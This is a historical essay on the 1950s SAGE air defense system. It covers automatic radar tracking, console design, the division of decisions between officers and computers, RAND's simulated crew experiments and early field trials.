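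If no usable return came in, the program moved the track forward at its last known speed and heading, and after repeated trouble it lowered the track's rating from good to fair to poor. For a poor track, the program dropped the rectangle test and used the same fractions in every direction, 9/16 for position and 1/8 for speed. This made both corrections larger along the direction of flight but halved the sideways correction to speed. After 13 poor frames, just over three minutes, the program marked the track as lost and stopped matching returns to it. A lost track kept moving on the screen, but its position was by then a guess, since an aircraft at 500 knots covers 27 miles in 13 frames.

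Ground clutter and heavy traffic mainly interfered with starting new tracks. Two stray echoes the right distance apart could look like a moving aircraft, so the designers used a device called the area discriminator to prevent automatic starts in the worst areas. The magazine Canadian Aviation describes it as a photoelectric tube mounted above a display console, where it picked up returns as they appeared on the screen. Staff covered these areas of the screen with overlays or semi-opaque paint so that returns there would not start tracks.

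### Starting, correcting and dropping tracks

Five airmen called track initiators watched the covered areas for aircraft and started tracks by hand, using a light gun and switches. Their supervisor was in charge of the area discriminator. So in practice the computer started tracks where the picture was clear, and people started them where it was crowded or confused. In 1957 the boundary between automatic and manual work still depended on the kind of individual judgment that Bell's reviewers had objected to.

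An automatic track began as "tentative" after two plausibly related returns. The program confirmed or deleted it as more returns came in, or an initiator could confirm it immediately. The program also deleted any tentative track within two miles of an established one, presumably to avoid following the same aircraft twice. That rule could have hidden a second aircraft flying close to the first. The program had a test for formations that split up, and initiators could also enter a split themselves. Once a track was established, the program tried to label it friendly. If that failed, the track was labeled "pending" until someone identified it.

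Other operators, called track monitors, handled established tracks that developed problems. The program checked each track for signs of difficulty and determined whether it needed a monitor's attention. A tracking officer could call up a track's history, restart it at a new position or drop it. Bleier and Vassalotti list commands for assigning monitors that the specifications required but the program still lacked in January 1957. Their memorandum gives no figures for how often monitors would have to intervene, so it cannot show how much labor automatic tracking saved.

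The computer did not track all aircraft automatically. Reports from picket ships, early warning aircraft and ground observers reached the direction center by voice or teletype, and staff entered them by hand. The computer moved each of these tracks forward at its reported speed for up to six minutes, or 50 nautical miles at 500 knots, while waiting for the next report.

The computer had a fixed number of places for tracks. If none was free for a fighter that had just taken off, the program made room by dropping other tracks. According to the memorandum's glossary, it dropped friendly aircraft first, then tentative tracks, then pending ones and finally "fakers", aircraft playing the part of bombers in exercises. It did not drop tracks already labeled hostile or unknown. Before deleting an established track, the program kept it marked for removal for one frame, and an alarm alerted the staff.

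This was a formal version of the slack that Volmar found in the manual system. A scope reader choosing which aircraft to leave out could consider where each one was heading. The program's rule went by label, so a bomber not yet identified could lose its place to a fighter.

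## Design documents: consoles and the decisions left to officers

Labels determined which tracks the computer kept. The computer applied some of these labels, and people at consoles applied the rest. Most of the staff also saw or changed the air picture mainly through the console, so its design determined much of what an officer could do.

### Why the designers kept people

Everett and colleagues wrote that people still did several jobs better than the computer. Operators could relay its output by telephone or radio. They could also recognize some patterns faster than any computer of the time and make more sense of them. Above all, the designers wanted officers to make tactical judgments, such as identifying aircraft and committing weapons.

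The designers had people relay information by voice telephone where automatic transmission was unnecessary, too expensive or not feasible. Computers in the 1950s were poor at recognizing patterns, a weakness that later ones might overcome. Everett and colleagues offer no evidence that an officer would make better tactical decisions than a program, and Forrester had suggested in 1952 that a simple rule might do as well. At a lecture transcribed in The Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), Paul Edwards said that the designers had contemplated launching weapons without human intervention. So officers probably kept these tactical decisions at least partly because the Air Force wanted an officer to be responsible for them.

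### The console

An operator and the computer worked in a loop. The computer drew a picture of part of the sector, and the operator selected an item and pressed buttons to say what should happen to it. The computer then either carried out the instruction and changed the picture, or rejected the instruction and displayed the reason.

The situation display was a 19-inch tube in the middle of the console. Its electron beam passed through tiny stencils shaped like letters and symbols, so the tube could draw a whole character at once. The screen showed a map of all or part of the sector, with letters, numbers and lines beside each aircraft. An operator could view different categories of track, radar data, or the points where the computer predicted that interceptors would meet their targets.

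Every two and a half seconds the computer generated about 200 types of display, containing up to 20,000 characters, 18,000 points and 5,000 lines. It stored them as a coded table on a magnetic drum, and separate equipment read the table and drew the right items at each console. Some items were always on an operator's screen, and others appeared when the operator selected them or requested that the computer prepare them. The computer could also force a high-priority display onto the screen.

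A second, smaller tube showed text, such as the weather at several air bases or the reason the computer had rejected an action. Everett and colleagues describe a four-inch tube, while IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central and AN/FSQ-8 Combat Control Central* (1959) describes a five-inch one in the console's upper right corner. Text stayed on this screen until the computer changed it.

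Operators used buttons and switches to request information, answer requests from the computer, or have a message transferred to another console. Each console could enter 25 to 100 bits at a time, and all of them together a little over 4,000. The computer read these inputs every several seconds. At one reading every five seconds, the entire staff could send about 800 bits a second, while the computer could generate more than 100,000 bits a second for their screens. Most of the information therefore flowed from the computer to the operators, who sent back short instructions about what they saw.

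Everett and colleagues give a response time of "only several seconds" for urgent work, such as guiding weapons or answering a request for a display. Other new data could take several minutes to affect the whole system.

### The light gun

Operators used a light gun to show the computer which of several hundred symbols on the screen they meant, because buttons were a clumsy way to do this. The gun contained a light sensor, which the operator held against a symbol. When the display's beam next lit that spot, the sensor sent a pulse to the computer, which could identify the symbol from the pulse's timing. The operator could then use the buttons to request information about the aircraft or give an instruction. According to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, operators also used the gun to assign identification numbers to aircraft.

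The light gun was older than SAGE. At a panel published by SIGGRAPH (1989), a computer graphics conference, the Whirlwind engineer Norman Taylor recalled a test program that ran through the computer's storage tubes and displayed each memory position as a spot of light. If a position failed, the program stopped there, and the engineers needed a way to identify the spot. Taylor said that Robert Everett invented the light gun for this purpose in one afternoon, in late 1948 or early 1949.

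Computer History Wiki's *Light pen* instead says that Whirlwind's engineers wanted the gun because they had found a joystick slow and hard to position on a chosen item. Both accounts could be true if Everett built the gun to find faulty memory and his colleagues then found it better than a joystick for picking out aircraft. History of Information's *The SAGE Air Defense System Built by IBM* also credits Everett but places the first light gun in SAGE, whose development it dates from 1954. Taylor's earlier date is more convincing because, although he was speaking 40 years after the event, he worked on the project and connected the invention with a particular test.

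### Surveillance and identification

More than 100 officers and airmen ran a sector from the fourth floor of the direction center. Radar inputs, air surveillance, identification, weapons control and sector command each had a separate room, as did training, simulation and the analysis of operations. One room needed as many as 50 operators.

The lecture transcript includes the script of an Air Force film, *In Your Defense*, which follows an imaginary raid from room to room. The film was publicity for SAGE, and everything in it goes well, but it shows who was supposed to do what. In the air surveillance room, tracking operators watch all the traffic in the sector. They pass an unidentified track to the identification room, where the staff determine that it is hostile.

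The computer had usually disposed of most of the traffic before this point. IBM describes three ways of identifying an aircraft:

- A Mark X transponder identified the aircraft automatically, and nobody in SAGE had to do anything further.
- All military and commercial flights had to file flight plans. The computer continuously compared these with the radar returns, counted how often an aircraft strayed from its course, and notified the staff each time.
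- Aircraft entering coastal areas had to use designated corridors, give prearranged check words and perform check maneuvers.

Staff used their judgment on aircraft that the computer had not matched to a flight plan. An unmatched track might be a bomber, or an airliner running late or blown off course. The computer could show the officer the track and the relevant flight plans, but the officer had to decide whether the difference mattered, and the track stayed "pending" until someone did.

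A harmless aircraft that failed to match would come to someone's attention, but a hostile aircraft that gave an acceptable transponder reply, or happened to fit a flight plan, could have been labeled friendly without anyone examining it. Officers had the authority to identify aircraft, but in practice they used it mainly on cases the program left unresolved.

### Choosing a weapon

In the film, an alarm sounds in the weapons room once the track is hostile. The senior director and senior weapons director assess the threat on their screens and assign the track to a weapons director, who decides to send interceptor aircraft. The weapons director then gives control of the aircraft to an intercept director, who supervises the attack.

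The intercept director's screen shows a short summary beside the fighters' symbol. "I" stands for interceptor, and "G" means that the tracking is good, which gives the officer some idea of how far to trust the position on the screen. The numbers 1 and 2 identify the weapons director and intercept director in charge. A line shows the fighters' heading, and the display gives their flight code, RL-15, and their target, track A-137.

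To help with the choice of weapon, the computer kept count of the weapons already committed, and air bases reported what they had available. *AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central*, an online encyclopedia article, says that the computer calculated one or more interception points for each possible assignment of an aircraft or missile. Crews in manual command posts had worked out these points with a hand-held calculator called the "Whiz Wheel".

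Lincoln's early papers did not make clear whether the computer's choice would take effect unless an officer stopped it. Les Earnest, who worked on weapons integration at Lincoln Laboratory, answered the question for launches at the 1998 lecture. He said SAGE could never launch a weapon without action by two levels of people. The weapons director had to designate the target and hand it to an intercept director, who then launched the missile or interceptor. If either failed to act, nothing was launched. Earnest was speaking decades later, but his group had designed the intercept director's console, and he called SAGE "a gigantic boondoggle", so he had no wish to flatter it.

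The second level may have been less strict for fighters than he remembered. The Computer History Museum's *SAGE Console Operator*, an Air Force photograph from McGuire, shows two men who "scramble" an interceptor, or order it to take off at once. The caption names First Lieutenant Theodore Cannon, a weapons director, and Staff Sergeant Elmer Flannagan, a weapons technician. One presses a button while the other uses a light gun. If the caption is accurate, a weapons director could get a fighter into the air before an intercept director took over, though by both accounts a person had to act.

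Army missiles had a separate chain of command. Lincoln Laboratory's *Biweekly Report* (1955) records that in July 1955 engineers were preparing to brief ADC on how SAGE could designate targets directly to antiaircraft batteries. General Mickelsen attacked this arrangement in December, and the compromise of 1956 modified it.

### How long an officer had

The published response times cover only the computer, not the time officers took to think. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much time they had. Suppose radar detects a bomber 200 nautical miles from the coast, flying straight toward it at 500 knots. A fighter based on the coast needs five minutes to take off and get up to speed, then flies out at 600 knots.

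If the order goes out immediately, the bomber is 158 miles away when the fighter starts toward it. They close at 1,100 knots and meet about 86 miles offshore. If identification and assignment take ten minutes, they meet only 41 miles offshore. With a 19-minute delay, the fighter can meet the bomber no farther out than the coast.

These figures are illustrative and leave out climbing, turning and any second attempt. They also assume a single bomber. Even so, a person had time to make a real decision about one aircraft. In a large raid, officers would have had to divide the same minutes among many tracks, and whether they had enough time for 50 at once depended on how quickly a crew could work through the displays.

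### Guidance by voice and data link

Once a fighter was in the air, the computer calculated its course to the target and later its course home. *The SAGE Air Defense System* (Jacobs, 1986), a memoir by a Lincoln engineer, dates the first live interception with Whirlwind to April 1951, so the basic idea was seven years old when the first sector opened.

At first, someone on the ground read heading, speed and altitude instructions to the pilot by radio. This method needed no new equipment in the aircraft, but every instruction passed through two people. An intercept director who thought a heading looked wrong could withhold it.

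The data link sent the same instructions to the aircraft as a digital radio message. In the version Earnest described, they appeared on a small cockpit display and the pilot still flew the aircraft. Lincoln's proposal of December 1952 would have let the computer send the course straight to the autopilot while the pilot and the intercept director watched. According to Earnest, SAGE never flew a fighter without a pilot aboard.

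The link saved the time spent talking, but it required exact agreement between the equipment on the ground and in the air. Earnest recalled that one contractor built the transmitter and another the receiver. The specifications gave the number of bits for each item but not which end of a number came first. The contractors chose opposite orders, and one of them had to redesign its equipment.

Another fault of the first guidance programs was that they ignored how much room an aircraft needs to turn. A fighter at 600 knots in a 45-degree bank turns in a circle with a radius of about five nautical miles and takes about 50 seconds to turn 90 degrees. A 500-knot bomber covers almost seven miles in that time. Successive corrections would still turn the fighter in roughly the right direction. But to attack from the side, it had to reach a particular position and then turn in, so Earnest's colleagues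 wrote a better version that allowed for the turn.

For a while nobody was clearly in charge of integrating the weapons with the computer. According to Jacobs's chronology, Lincoln urged the Air Force in April 1956 to find an organization for the job. The Air Force asked Lincoln itself to do it in September, and Lincoln declined. A weapons integration group assembled at Hanscom Field in May 1957, about a year before the first sector opened.

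### BOMARC

BOMARC was a long-range antiaircraft missile and had no pilot to receive instructions. A rocket launched it vertically, and a ramjet, a jet engine that works only at high speed, then carried it toward the target at high altitude. The direction center's computer had separate storage for messages to BOMARC and steered the missile during its climb and cruise. Near the target, the ground system signaled the missile to start searching with its own radar, which was supposed to find the bomber below so that the missile could dive on it.

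The online encyclopedia article describes a "fire button" at the direction center. Earnest explained that the button alone was not enough to launch a missile, which also had to receive a direction, speed and altitude within a set time. This safeguard proved important when his team examined the risk of accidental launches.

The later BOMARC B entered service in 1961. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives its range as 440 miles and notes that its solid-fuel booster let it launch almost instantly. In the example of the approaching bomber, this would have saved most of the five minutes allowed for takeoff, which officers could have used to check an identification. They had more reason to check before launching a missile than before sending a fighter, because a fighter pilot might get close enough to see that the target was an airliner.

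### Command

The sector commander had a command post with its own console, from which he could follow the whole battle and direct the officers in the other rooms. The combat center was above him in the chain of command. According to IBM, the center's staff allocated weapons among sectors, judged the strength and direction of an attack, set the level of alert and coordinated with neighboring combat centers. They did not normally control individual interceptions.

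The combat center's computer received the sectors' pictures automatically and combined them into one, so a commander could see the battle within seconds. But at the time of IBM's manual, the combat center could send instructions to its direction centers only by voice telephone.

### The division of labor

The table sets out the normal division of work. The last column follows from how the equipment worked and from the rules for launching.

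| Task | Computer's part | Person's part | If nobody acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Started and followed tracks where the returns were clear | Started tracks in cluttered areas and repaired those in trouble | Clear tracks continued, but an aircraft in clutter might never get a track |
| Identification | Matched tracks with transponder replies and flight plans | Judged the tracks that did not match | Matched tracks stayed friendly and the others stayed pending |
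| Weapons assignment | Displayed interception points and the status of weapons | Chose the weapon and its target | No weapon was assigned |
| Launch | Transmitted the order | Gave the order | Nothing was launched |
| Guidance by voice | Calculated heading, speed and altitude | Read them to the pilot, who flew the aircraft | The pilot received no new instructions |
| Guidance by data link | Calculated and sent the instructions | Supervised from the ground, while the pilot flew | Instructions kept arriving |
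| BOMARC guidance | Steered the missile through climb and cruise | Supervised from the ground | The missile continued toward its target |
| Supervision of sectors | Combined the sectors' pictures | Allocated weapons and telephoned orders | Each sector fought with the weapons it had |

If no one acted before launch, the weapon stayed on the ground. After launch, the effect of inaction depended on the equipment. With voice control, instructions stopped if the intercept director said nothing, but with a data link the computer kept sending them until someone intervened.

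Fewer people could change the outcome as an attack went on, so the most consequential human decisions came early, when the information was often poorest. Before launch, officers in the identification room, the weapons room and the command post could all question a target. Once a fighter was in flight, most of that responsibility passed to one intercept director and the pilot, and the pilot could still refuse to fire. Ground staff could reach a BOMARC missile only through the computer's messages, and once it dived, its own radar guided it.

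### What officers could check

Officers kept formal authority over identification and weapons, but they made their decisions from information the system had already selected. Everett and colleagues thought the computer's ability to summarize and filter the picture for each operator was as important as its ability to store the complete picture. A sector had too many tracks for anyone to work from an unfiltered screen.

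The hostile track a weapons director saw depended on how the radar site's equipment and the tracking program had processed the data, and on which cluttered areas staff had masked. Even when an operator called up "radar data", the site's equipment had already processed it. When the officer entered a decision by pressing a button, the program could reject the input.

Operators with telephones could ask colleagues about a doubtful track instead of relying only on the screen, and some could call people outside the building. According to 26 NORAD Region's *SAGE Programming Agency* (1970), an Air Force manual, programs ran automatically or semi-automatically depending on how the operations staff set their switches. Staff could therefore change how much the computer did during a shift, but only by choosing among settings that the programmers had provided.

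*SAGE Documents*, a web page, reprints a *Wired* magazine item in which Dag Spicer, a museum curator, says that staff occasionally saw "attacks" that came from training tapes someone had left running. The simulated bombers evidently looked real enough to cause alarm. Staff quickly worked out what had happened, so they must have had some way to check besides the tracks themselves. Spicer's account is secondhand and gives no date or place, so it is weak evidence of how often this happened.

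Most of the people who set these limits were engineers, though the Air Force reviewed their work. Lincoln Laboratory's *Organization and Tasks of Division 6* (1954) made a single group responsible for writing the programs, planning SAGE's operation and training the crews. In 1955 Lincoln's staff wrote separate specifications for each function, including weapons assignment and intercept direction. They waited for ADC's agreement before revising the identification specification, and discussed the draft on intercept direction with an Air Force wing.

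James Wong, one of the RAND programmers who joined the project in 1955, remembered the specifications as so vague and incomplete that three programmers could read them in three different ways. The team spent much time tightening them before writing any code. Where the team missed a gap, a programmer's interpretation could have determined what an officer's button did.

Changing the program could be slow. Programmers at a direction center could make emergency repairs but were not allowed to alter the master tape. They sent their changes to the main programming staff, who combined them into a new version for all the sites. Earnest recalled that new versions were typically many months apart.

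## Laboratory experiments on air defense crews

While Lincoln Laboratory's engineers worked out how much of air defense a computer could take over, psychologists were studying how well people did this kind of work. In 1951 ten of them published lists of the abilities in which people surpassed machines and those in which machines surpassed people. Another group worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization whose main client was the Air Force. From 1952 to 1954 this group built in California a copy of a radar station's control room and watched four crews run it. By the group's account, the crews learned to handle several times as much traffic. The Air Force turned the experiment into a training program, which it later extended to SAGE.

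### The Fitts lists

Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited the 1951 lists as part of a research plan for the Air Navigation Development Board. Air traffic controllers, like air defense crews, followed many aircraft at once and passed information by voice. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) described four possible systems. Machines could do everything; machines could do everything while people monitored them; "semi-automatic" machinery could do most of the work and leave people certain critical functions; or people could stay in charge and use better displays and computers. SAGE came closest to the semi-automatic system, and Michigan's ADIS to the one with people in charge. Later researchers divided the same range into finer levels of automation.

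To help engineers choose, the psychologists concluded that people surpassed the machines of their day in six abilities:

- detecting very faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns of light or sound
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts
- reasoning inductively, from particular cases to a general principle
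- exercising judgment

Machines surpassed people in five:

- responding quickly to signals and applying great force smoothly
- performing repetitive, routine tasks
- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
- reasoning deductively, which included calculation
- doing many different things at once

The evidence for these items was uneven. Researchers had good measurements of the senses and of reaction times. For example, the human eye could detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. After being blindfolded and disoriented, pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin correcting the aircraft once they could see their instruments. For other items, Fitts and colleagues had little more than informed opinion, and they admitted it. They suggested that people might cope with overload better than machines because automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely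 in disasters, when human operators could probably have put some calls through. But they called any general rule based on this "highly problematical".

The psychologists advised most firmly against having people monitor machines. People with little to do become bored and inattentive, and an operator who has not been following the traffic cannot take over sensibly when the machine fails. They proposed instead that machines monitor people and stop them from, for example, assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, expected some readers to disagree and thought experiments could settle the matter. SAGE's designers nevertheless gave intercept directors a job that, with the data link, was mostly monitoring.

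Later critics objected that dividing work according to such lists treats people and machines as interchangeable parts, when taking a task away from a person also changes the rest of that person's job. An operator who no longer plots every aircraft, for instance, may lose the running knowledge of the traffic that made good judgment possible. Fitts and colleagues had made much the same point about monitoring but did not include it in the lists. One of their reviewers, T. Gordon, had also warned against relying only on a "machine" model of human behavior, since what people do depends on more than the information they receive. The objection is strong against using the lists as a design method, but Fitts and colleagues had offered them as a starting point and made further research on the question the first objective of their plan.

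### A radar station in a pool hall

RAND's psychologists studied whole crews instead of separate abilities. Sweetland and Haythorn (1961), in *An analysis of the decision-making functions of a simulated air defense direction center*, trace the work to disappointment with the manual direction centers, the control rooms of radar stations. The hardware was excellent, they write, so the fault had to lie in the way people used it. They overlook the delays of passing plots by telephone. But RAND's analysts had a better reason to study crews. According to Volmar, they had noticed during ADC's exercises that once traffic passed a certain point, a crew handled fewer aircraft than it had under a lighter load.

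The psychologist John Kennedy wanted to measure this effect. He knew of experiments at MIT in which five people each held one piece of a puzzle and had to solve it by passing notes through slots in a partition. He thought a direction center posed the same kind of problem, since nobody in it had all the information. He and two other psychologists, William Biel and Robert Chapman, set up the Systems Research Laboratory with a mathematician, Allen Newell, in space that RAND rented from a Santa Monica pool hall.

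The experimenters copied the direction center at McChord Air Force Base, near Tacoma, Washington, including its plotting tables, status boards and telephones, and trained their crews on the local operating procedures. They recorded the crews' communications and watched from a mezzanine behind one-way glass.

The radar picture was the hardest thing to imitate. The simulated region covered 100,000 square miles, and the crew saw a new picture every 30 seconds, about half as often as on a real radar. A four-hour session therefore needed 480 pictures. Even with only 20 aircraft in the air, RAND's calculating machines had to work out nearly 10,000 positions. The aircraft had to follow believable routes and drop out of sight behind mountains. The machines printed each picture on paper, with a "1" for a possible single aircraft and an "8" for a probable formation. A wooden cabinet with a light inside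 stood in for the radar screen, and a motor advanced the sheets through it.

Newell (1955), in *Description of the Air-Defense Experiments II*, wrote that the aim was to create an environment that suited the crew's task and allowed enough control to collect useful data. Calculating the traffic in advance provided that control, but it meant that the aircraft could not react to the crew's actions. When an interceptor reached its target, the staff worked out the result by hand. Chapman (1957), in *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory*, defended the precalculated traffic by arguing that a crew's actions had little effect on it. This is reasonable for airliners, but a bomber crew that saw a fighter coming would probably have reacted.

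### The four runs

The experimenters named each run after the radio call sign of its imaginary station. The details in the table come from Volmar and from Marzocco's *The Story of SDD* (1956), an internal RAND history.

| Run | Date | Crew | Length | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casey | February to June 1952 | 28 college students | 54 sessions, most of four hours | To study how a crew behaves under load |
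| Cowboy | January and February 1953 | About 40 Air Force men | 22 eight-hour sessions | To repeat the study with a military crew |
| Cobra | February 1954 | Military | Five weeks | To train new RAND staff |
| Cogwheel | June 1954 | Military | Two weeks | To teach Air Force officers to run such exercises |

Chapman's summary describes every run as using about 40 men for six weeks, which does not match the Casey or Cogwheel runs. Chapman probably rounded the figures for a conference audience.

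In Casey, the students did better from the start than the military crew that RAND had observed at Tacoma. As the weeks passed, they handled similar traffic with less and less effort. The experimenters wondered whether the students were simply responding to being watched, so they ended with two seven-hour sessions of much more complicated traffic. The students handled the first session impressively. In the last hours of the second, their rate of successful identifications and interceptions fell far below their earlier record, which finally gave Kennedy the breakdown he wanted to study.

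For Cowboy, the experimenters simulated a neighboring direction center and the control center above it, and raised the difficulty in steps from the beginning. They reported the results to the crews, who discussed them in informal debriefings and suggested their own remedies. Chapman compared this with the error signal in an automatic control device. If the men wanted to reach the system's goal and could see how far short they had fallen, the gap should prompt them to change their methods.

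### What the crews learned

Chapman reported that the crews "increased their load-carrying capacity several fold", but he did not give the traffic levels at which they started and finished. The four founders' fullest published account, *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments* (1959), does not show these levels either, because its graphs have no numbers on the vertical axis. The Air Force had classified Cowboy's performance figures, and Volmar found that they were never published. Volmar notes that the later traffic problems were about ten times as complex as the light loads first planned for Casey, but this does not show how much of that traffic the crews handled well.

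Chapman was clearer about how the crews improved. They learned to tell important information from unimportant information, and they found shortcuts in their procedures. Suppose, as an invented example, that a plotter needs ten seconds to mark a position and marks every aircraft once a minute. The plotter can follow six aircraft. If the crew decides that aircraft identified as friendly need a new mark only every three minutes, the plotter can follow two unidentified aircraft and ten friendly ones with just over five marks a minute. If the crew also shortens its telephone messages so that each mark takes seven seconds, the same plotter can follow three unidentified aircraft and fifteen friendly ones, three times the original number, with the same equipment.

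With the shortcut, an aircraft labeled friendly and flying at 500 knots could go 25 nautical miles off its route before anyone marked it again. Whether this risk was sensible depended on how well the crew identified aircraft, so a count of aircraft handled is not enough to judge the new method.

The Royal Air Force already had officers filtering reports before World War II proved the practice useful, and ADC's own filter centers did similar work. The experimenters seem to have been surprised that students with no air defense experience arrived at the same practice by themselves.

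### Flexible crews as a resource for design

The founders drew a conclusion about design as well as training, arguing in 1959 that a complex system could perform as its owners wanted only if the owners designed and managed it to be flexible, and that the way to do this was to use people's ability to learn. They compared a crew to an organism adapting to its surroundings. In practice, a designer would leave a crew some freedom to rearrange its work, show it the results and let it find procedures the designer had not foreseen.

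The Fitts lists included flexibility as one of six items and treated it as a trait of the individual operator. RAND's psychologists went further and attributed it to the crew, whose members could change who told what to whom. This flexibility was close to the slack that Volmar found in manual crews.

The experiments only weakly support such a broad claim. RAND tested only four crews and had no untrained comparison group. Each crew received practice, feedback and a gradually rising load together, so nobody can tell how much each of the three contributed. RAND also didn't hold a crew to the written procedures to see how much worse it would do. Marzocco writes that Cowboy's crew learned to cope with problems that would have been impossible without such training, but to test this, the experimenters would have had to give those problems to an untrained crew.

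Raising the load in steps also makes "several fold" hard to interpret, because a crew that starts with light traffic can't show how much it could already handle. If it could have handled twice the opening load on the first day, a fourfold increase in load would reflect only a twofold gain from learning, with the rest due to the schedule.

The experimenters were also part of what they were measuring. *Simulating Systems Expertise* (2014), a historian's conference paper, describes how they had to intervene constantly to keep the simulation going. It concludes that they gained experience in simulating air defense but little theory of how to organize people and machines. The founders acknowledged in 1959 that they had been "searching for a framework rather than testing a hypothesis". By then the four had gone separate ways, leaving much of the data unanalyzed.

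It is still plausible that the crews improved a great deal, since practice usually helps and the military crew repeated what the students had done. There is much weaker evidence that flexibility caused the improvement, or that a system designed around flexibility would outperform a more rigid one.

### The System Training Program

ADC was more interested in the simulated raids than in the theory. It had used the term "system training" since 1949 for exercises involving a whole ground and air crew, but exercises with real aircraft were expensive. In May 1952, before Casey had finished, RAND's president offered ADC's vice commander, General Frederic Smith, a way to produce complicated exercises for about $500 a session. Smith watched part of Cowboy in February 1953 and was "tremendously impressed". A joint study group recommended the program in May 1953, and in August RAND signed a $1.2 million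 contract to develop it and try it in southern California.

The field version put the raids on a crew's own radar screens. RAND's computer calculated the flights and controlled a camera that recorded them as spots on 70-millimeter film. At the radar station, a machine read the film and turned the spots into radar signals. Staff followed scripts to make the telephone calls that would have come from outside, and an operator steered the simulated interceptors by hand. The film could not change during an exercise, so a bomber the crew had shot down kept flying across the screen. Afterward the crew held a debriefing, as in the laboratory.

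The first station received the program in August 1954, and Air Force testers soon found the equipment unsuitable without changes. It passed a second test a year later. In the meantime, Air Force headquarters had approved the program for 152 sites. By May 1956 RAND had installed it in seven air divisions, and each received two new exercises a month.

In three controlled studies between 1956 and 1958, researchers tested whether the training worked by comparing crews that took part in the exercises with crews on the same rotation that did not. One study covered an entire air division, and the other two each covered a single direction center. Two of the three found statistically significant improvements, but only on some of the measures. Volmar, who summarizes the studies, does not say how large the gains were.

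These studies had comparison groups, which the laboratory experiments lacked, but conditions at working stations undid much of the benefit. Equipment failed, men transferred in and out of the crews, and commanders cancelled or shortened sessions. An air defense emergency ended one follow-up trial. The researchers also worked for the organization that was selling the program, first as a division of RAND and then as the System Development Corporation, which RAND spun off in December 1957. The results are modest evidence that the exercises helped with some tasks, but they do not confirm a severalfold gain in capacity. ADC had committed to the program before it had any of these results.

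### From manual stations to SAGE

RAND and Lincoln Laboratory began discussing a version of the training for SAGE in 1954. Two years earlier, Forrester had estimated that crews would need only a month of training to regain their old efficiency. Marzocco expected SAGE to need more people than the manual system, with greater individual skill and better teamwork. His division stood to gain from selling training, but it had also observed crews at work, while Forrester had not based his estimate on such observations. ADC asked RAND to provide the training and much of the computer programming, partly because RAND had gained experience with large programs by producing the exercises. The simulated raids ran on the computer system in SAGE centers.

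The laboratory crews had worked without a computer like SAGE's, which makes their results hard to apply to SAGE. Much of what they learned concerned plotting and telephoning, which SAGE automated. A plotter could decide to mark friendly aircraft less often, but a SAGE operator could make the tracking program do the same only if the programmers had provided a switch for it. SAGE crews could still learn which tracks to examine first, whom to call and when to distrust the screen. But the RAND experiments cannot show how much this learning would have helped, or whether people who had practiced with a computer would have coped when it failed.

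Engineers at the University of Illinois tested Cornfield, an air defense system with a computer at its center. Sinaiko and Shpiner (1960) report in *Experiments on the Performance of an Automatic Air Defense System* that it generally performed very well in a 1958 experiment, whether it ran automatically or with some human intervention. They then removed the operators and let the computer evaluate threats, choose interceptors and guide them. Six interceptors kept every simulated aircraft out of the defended area when there were 22 to 37 aircraft and at most 17 were headed there. When 60 aircraft all headed for the area, about 19 got in.

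This gives some support to Forrester's suspicion that a simple rule could assign weapons as well as an officer. But every simulated aircraft gave a strong radar signal with no background noise, and the computer counted a kill whenever an interceptor came within five miles. The engineers had left out clutter, doubtful identifications and jamming, the conditions in which SAGE's designers expected to need people most.

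## Trials and exercises: capacity, jamming and whether the system worked

The Illinois engineers could leave out clutter and jamming because they simulated their radar signals. Lincoln Laboratory had to make its computer work with real radars, and its engineers began tests over New England in 1953. They soon found that a computer and its operators could follow ordinary aircraft and guide fighters to them. It is much less clear whether the system would have worked against bombers that jammed the radars, and people who built and ran SAGE were still arguing about it 60 years later.

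### The Cape Cod System

The first Cape Cod tests, in September 1953, used only simulated data. In later tests, B-47 jet bombers played the Soviet attackers, and fighters took off from four Air Force bases to intercept them. The full network had three long-range radars, three height finders and eleven "gap fillers", short-range radars that covered the low-altitude spaces between the larger ones. But at the end of 1953, according to McMullen, the engineers were preparing tests with only one long-range radar and two short-range ones, and at most 64 tracks. That limit was higher than the 48 aircraft the system could officially follow, perhaps because the computer also carried tentative tracks that turned out to be false.

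IBM describes different aims for the two years. In 1953 the engineers wanted to find and fix obvious problems, and did not try to collect complete statistics. In 1954 they added radar coverage, made small improvements to the operators' positions, and set out to measure capacity and accuracy. IBM's manual does not give the measurements. The 1953 trials were good evidence that the idea was workable, but they could not show what share of a raid the system would stop.

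The radars were a serious weakness. Ward and Naka's Lincoln Laboratory history, *Long-Range UHF Radars for Ground Control of Airborne Interceptors* (2000), reports that mountains, buildings, rain and flocks of birds produced many false targets. Staff had to mask the affected areas before the computer could track anything, and by 1954 the masked share of the coverage was unacceptably large. The radars also dated from a time when aircraft seldom flew much above 20,000 feet, so a jet bomber could fly above their beams.

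### The Experimental SAGE Subsector

The next trial system covered a square about 400 nautical miles on a side, centered on South Truro, Massachusetts. Its computer, the XD-1, was a single prototype of the AN/FSQ-7 in Lexington. According to IBM, the radar inputs resembled those of a working sector in number and type, and an Air Force data link allowed experiments with suitably equipped aircraft. Engineers used the system to check reliability, computer programs and operating procedures, and to win the Air Force's approval. They ran three system operation tests between November 1955 and November 1956, during which controllers still gave pilots instructions by voice.

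IBM dates the subsector's completion to 1955, but important parts were missing because Burroughs was late with the AN/FST-2 machines for the radar sites. The company had expected the single-unit version to need 800 vacuum tubes, but by the end of 1955 it had 3,300. The first operation test began without any of the machines. The first one reached the radar at Bath, Maine, in February 1956, followed by others at Montauk, New York, in June and South Truro in August. By the time South Truro received its machine, IBM had already delivered the first production computer to McGuire.

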